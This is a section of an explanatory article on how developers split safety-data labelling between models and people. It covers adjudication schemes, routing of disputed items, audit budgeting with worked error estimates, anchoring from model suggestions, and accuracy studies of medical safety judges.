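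Only people can check for mistakes that both graders share. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI had reviewers compare responses side by side, in random order and with the models' names hidden, and rate the safety of each from 0 to 3. The same procedure would suit a comparison of human and model labels. To save time, reviewers could look only at prompts where the two chatbots respond differently, since the others can't affect which one is rated safer. The reviewers should not be the people who labelled the training data, because the chatbot trained on human labels may have learned those people's mistakes.

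## Dividing the work between models and people

Even with their best prompts, models passed the replacement test of Omar and colleagues in only 95 of 201 cases. Many projects therefore need people to do at least part of the labelling. The developer must decide whether a model or a person labels an item first and which items to check again, and these decisions largely determine which mistakes stay in the data.

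### People label, models look for mistakes

The arrangement with the most human work has three steps:

1. Raters label every item without seeing a model's answer.
2. A model labels the same items.
3. Someone re-examines the items on which the model and the raters differ.

He and colleagues used a version of this approach. They adjudicated the 4,032 items on which their two raters disagreed, as well as the 932 on which the raters agreed but a model chose a different label.

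Adjudicating an item took four more human judgements (one proposal and three votes), so the 932 items added only 3,728 judgements to the 55,638 that the raters had already made, an increase of under 7%. The 932 labels were only suspected of being wrong, since the model may have been wrong instead. The procedure also did not recheck the 22,855 items on which both raters and the model agreed, so any mistake common to all three stayed in the data.

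Models are particularly useful for finding things that tired people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which isn't about safety, labels what a text reveals about its speaker. Annotators worked through more than 10,000 items and saw a model's answers only after giving their own. An expert then relabelled a set of items chosen for disagreement. In several cases the model caught something the annotators had missed, such as the clue about the speaker's diet in an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" A rater who has read hundreds of harmless requests could similarly miss a passing mention of a weapon.

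### Aegis 2.0

For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues asked people to label whole conversations, because labelling each prompt and response separately would have made the task too cumbersome. They left part of the judgement about responses to models.

All 12 annotators lived in the United States. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering. They volunteered for the project, signed an acknowledgement that it involved adult content, and met the project leads regularly to discuss whether they were still comfortable with the material.

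For each item, an annotator chose "Safe", one or more harm categories, or "Needs Caution" if there was too little context to decide. If no category fitted, the annotator chose "Other" and could describe the hazard in free text. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these free-text answers into nine new categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation, so the annotators also helped to extend the policy.

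The labelling software hid each annotator's work from the others. Two or three times a week, the leads rechecked at least 15% of the items that three annotators had finished, and sent back corrections with explanations. Annotators also had at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels, and attended group training about every two weeks. If Ghosh and colleagues calculated the agreement of about 74% after these corrections, the annotators' initial labels agreed less often.

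People gave 86,736 labels to 29,048 items, just under three per item, although the stated minimum was three. The majority label was "unsafe" for 15,012 items, "safe" for 10,196 and "Needs Caution" for 3,840. Ghosh and colleagues counted the "Needs Caution" items as safe when they trained their guard model, which made 52% of the items unsafe. Counting them as unsafe would have raised that share to 65%.

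A jury of three models then judged the responses in conversations that people had marked unsafe. To choose the jury, Ghosh and colleagues tested four models and eight prompt templates against WildGuard's labels on 2,000 random items. They left out Nemotron-4-340B because its labels were strongly correlated with those of two other candidates, and the panel matched WildGuard slightly better without it. This makes sense because a panel of similar models has few independent votes. But two of the three models they kept, Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral-NeMo, come from the same company and could outvote the third, Gemma-2-27B, whenever they made the same mistake. Using WildGuard's labels as the standard also favoured candidates that shared its errors.

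The jury's harm categories were less reliable than its safe/unsafe votes. The final record included every category that any of the three models listed, so one model's mistake could add a wrong category.

The dataset also includes 5,200 responses that a model wrote to avoid engaging with harmful prompts. All received the tag "safe" without human labelling. Some of the model's strategies, such as offering educational information, went beyond refusal, and the resulting responses could include harmful details. Having people check a few hundred of the responses would show how often this happened.

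### Sending difficult items to people

When models label first, people can concentrate on the items that are difficult for the models to label. The developer might send people every item on which a panel of models disagrees, or every item to which a single model gives a probability of "unsafe" between 0.2 and 0.8. Under the second rule, a diary request with a probability of 0.35 would go to a person, and one with 0.97 would keep the model's label.

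The developer can also learn the routing rule from data, as *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) does for preference pairs. A learned rule can use features of the item, such as its subject, so it could send people a type of request that models label confidently but inaccurately. Training the rule requires items with both human and model labels.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a preference dataset in which people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. In an earlier test, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set brought almost no improvement, while curated pairs brought steady gains. The developers credit most of the improvement to the small human share, but they also report that the largest gains came in the automatic stage, so the separate contribution of the human labels is unclear.

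Routing by confidence fails when a model confidently applies the wrong rule. According to an article from Caltech, a confident model may be using a different definition from the researcher's. Suppose the policy lets people open a dead relative's diary, but every model in a panel has learned to treat all locked diaries as private. The models will agree with high confidence, so no person will see the request.

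### A budget for 100,000 items

Suppose a panel labels 100,000 items and disagrees on 4% of them. Three people label each of the 4,000 disputed items and each item in a random sample of 2,000 from the 96,000 undisputed ones. Suppose also that the panel's majority is wrong on 30% of the disputed items and 1.5% of the undisputed ones. The human majority is wrong on 10% of the disputed items and none of the undisputed sample.

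| | Items | Wrong before review | Items people label | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 4,000 | 1,200 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Undisputed | 96,000 | 1,440 | 2,000 | 1,410 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,640 | 6,000 | 1,810 |

The undisputed items contain more mistakes in total than the disputed ones, although their error rate is a twentieth as high. Reviewing every disputed item removes 800 mistakes, or 30% of the total. Without the audit, the developer might assume that the only mistakes left were the 400 among the disputed items.

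The audit corrects only about 30 mistakes, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many of the undisputed items have wrong tags. Thirty wrong tags in 2,000 audited items imply about 1,440 among all the undisputed items, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 930 to 1,950.

The audit can also show what kind of mistake the models share. If 20 of the 30 wrong tags concern the diaries of dead relatives, there are probably around 960 such mistakes among the undisputed items. The developer can clarify the rule, search for similar requests and relabel them. That could remove more mistakes than reviewing all 4,000 disputed items did.

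Rarer problems are easy to miss. If the models share a mistake that affects 96 of the 96,000 items, an audit of 2,000 items has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and an audit of 500 has a 39% chance. Even then, an auditor who finds only one may take it for a random slip. When unsafe items are rare, the developer should audit flagged and unflagged items separately and reweight the results, as Glass and Miron did for CompOrca.

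The example requires 18,000 human labels, compared with 300,000 if three people labelled everything. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, each labelled pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 18,000 labels would cost $1,800 to $12,600 and 300,000 would cost $30,000 to $210,000, though safety labels probably cost more.

A dispute rate of 4% may also be too low. In Oesterling and colleagues' comparison, every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails items. At 20%, the developer would need 66,000 human labels, which is still less than a quarter of the full number.

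### When people see the model's label first

One way to divide the work is to show reviewers the model's tag and ask them to confirm or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions on 410 crowd workers. The workers marked themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, in excerpts from community conversations. The task did not involve safety labels, but like safety labelling it required judgement, and people often disagreed.

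In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text, as text attributed to AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
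| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The model's suggestions changed what people chose, but people who saw them took seconds longer, which may be because they were also asked how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain why they followed the model.

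Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can point out a theme that a reader overlooked. The experiment had no independent correct answers, so it can't show how often this happened. But the effect on the results was large. People working alone found one theme, basing decisions on data, in four excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19.

The suggestions also made the models look much better. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its answers. Llama 3.1's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A developer with only the second set of labels would have concluded that both models were good at the task.

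In the budget example, suppose reviewers who see the panel's tags accept half of the wrong ones they would have rejected on their own. They would find 15 mistakes in the sample instead of 30, and the developer would estimate 720 wrong tags among the undisputed items when there are 1,440. The reviewers would also agree with each other more often, because they would all be leaning toward the same answer.

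Schroeder et al. note that specialists may be less easily swayed than crowd workers. A developer can measure this by showing reviewers some tags known to be wrong and counting how many they accept. It is safer to hide the model's tag until the reviewer has answered, as *WhoSaidIt* did. He et al. did this when they checked a model that judged chatbots' answers. Two people reviewed 150 answers without seeing the model's verdicts or knowing which system had produced each answer. They agreed with the model 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the benchmark and the reviewer, and deference to its verdicts could not have raised those figures.

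Reviewers can also pick up hints from how they receive items. If they receive only disputed items, they know each one is difficult and may hesitate to call anything clearly safe. Mixing the disputed items with the audit sample in a single queue avoids this without extra work.

### Specialists write the policy, models apply it

Developers differ widely on how much labelling people should do. NVIDIA had people label most of Aegis 2.0, while Alibaba had models vote on Qwen3Guard's unlabelled data. Cisco, which sells tools for securing AI systems, wants its specialists to stop labelling conversations altogether.

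Cisco's procedure covers one type of harm at a time, such as harassment:

1. A specialist decides what the category should mean.
2. A model drafts a definition of more than 300 lines, with a flowchart, examples and rulings on borderline cases.
3. Models from different companies label real conversations, reading the full definition each time.
4. Where the models disagree, a model finds the unclear passage and proposes a change.
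5. The specialist accepts, edits or rejects the change.

The models give each conversation two labels, one for whether the user tried to cause harm and one for whether harmful material appeared. If a user asks for help opening a flatmate's diary and the chatbot refuses, the first label is "yes" and the second is "no". Using two labels avoids the ambiguity in Aegis 2.0's conversation labels.

Longer definitions made the models much more consistent. Two leading models disagreed on up to 66 of every 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, when given a one-paragraph definition, but on fewer than three when given the long one. Three models also agreed unanimously on users' intent more often than three people who had read the same long definition. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*,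 argue that people can't keep such a long definition in mind and fall back on intuition.

That explanation is plausible, but Cisco also found that annotators tended to put a conversation into a single category instead of checking each category separately. Asking people about one category at a time might fix part of the problem. How well people apply a document written for models is also poor evidence of how well they could apply a shorter one.

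These results measure consistency, not correctness, and the consistency may be lower for rare harms. If only five of the 1,000 contained hate speech, three disagreements could involve more than half of them. The procedure for improving the definition starts from disagreements between models, so it has the same weakness as reviewing only disputed items. If every model misreads a rule in the same way, nobody proposes a change. This is a real concern because Alloula and colleagues found that models often keep the usual meaning of "unsafe" under an altered policy.

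The specialist would struggle to notice such a mistake because they have not labelled any conversations or memorised the full definition. They could check whether the models apply the category as intended by labelling a few hundred random conversations before seeing the models' answers, which would take a few days at most.

### Medicine and personal advice

Specialists' time is scarcest in fields such as medicine, so choosing which part of the work they do matters most there. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute used specialists early and a small model afterwards. Nine expert advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches, helped write rules for grading harm from 0 to 4 in advice about physical health, mental health, careers and relationships. Licensed professionals graded sample responses,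 and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the grades.

The trained model gave the correct grade 70% of the time. A version that only separated safe advice (grades 0 and 1) from harmful advice (grades 3 and 4) was right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the same model without this training and 93% for GPT-4o. Training on the specialists' labels therefore made a small model slightly more accurate than a much stronger general one. But the comparison leaves out grade 2, where the decision is hardest, so 96% probably overstates how accurate the model would be on all advice.

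The researchers then used the model as a filter in a trial in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o. The filter checked every message and triggered a replacement for any it flagged. People later reviewed the flagged messages and concluded that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these. The estimate leaves out any harmful messages the filter missed, since people reviewed only the flagged ones. Finding the missed messages would take a large audit, because even at a rate of 0.09%, a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain only about two.

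General models do less well as medical judges than one would expect from how often they agree with people. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini and two medically trained annotators rated 88 conversations. On safety guidance, the model agreed with each annotator more often (65.9% and 76.1% of the time) than the annotators agreed with each other (56.8%). But it gave 61 conversations the top overall rating of "Strong", while people gave that rating to 42 after settling their differences. At least 19 conversations therefore got a higher rating from the model than from people, and a developer who used this model to filter medical advice would let too much through.

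Other medical judges err toward caution. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had a model and two experts decide whether counselling responses were harmful. The model flagged 91.5% to 95.2% of the responses that the experts considered harmful, and overall agreement was 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Together, these figures imply that most of the responses were harmful and that the model also flagged roughly half or more of the harmless ones. Such a model could screen responses for specialists to review, but its flags alone would be a poor reason to delete a response.

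In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of models came within one point of licensed clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the quality being scored, with clinical safety the lowest. The clinicians came within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time, so the models did reasonably well by comparison. The models also tended to score more strictly than the clinicians. But a one-point difference can matter if it determines whether a developer keeps or deletes a piece of advice.

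Developers can also save specialists' time by having them label things that can be reused. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), experts supplied 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible medical actions in 100 cases, an average of three per action, and the researchers used the same ratings to test 45 models. The experts rated the harm of leaving out an appropriate action as well as the harm of taking a wrong one. Safety tags for instruction data rarely capture omissions, because raters and models look for harmful text. For example, a labeller may find nothing to flag in an answer that tells someone with chest pain to rest but doesn't mention calling an ambulance.
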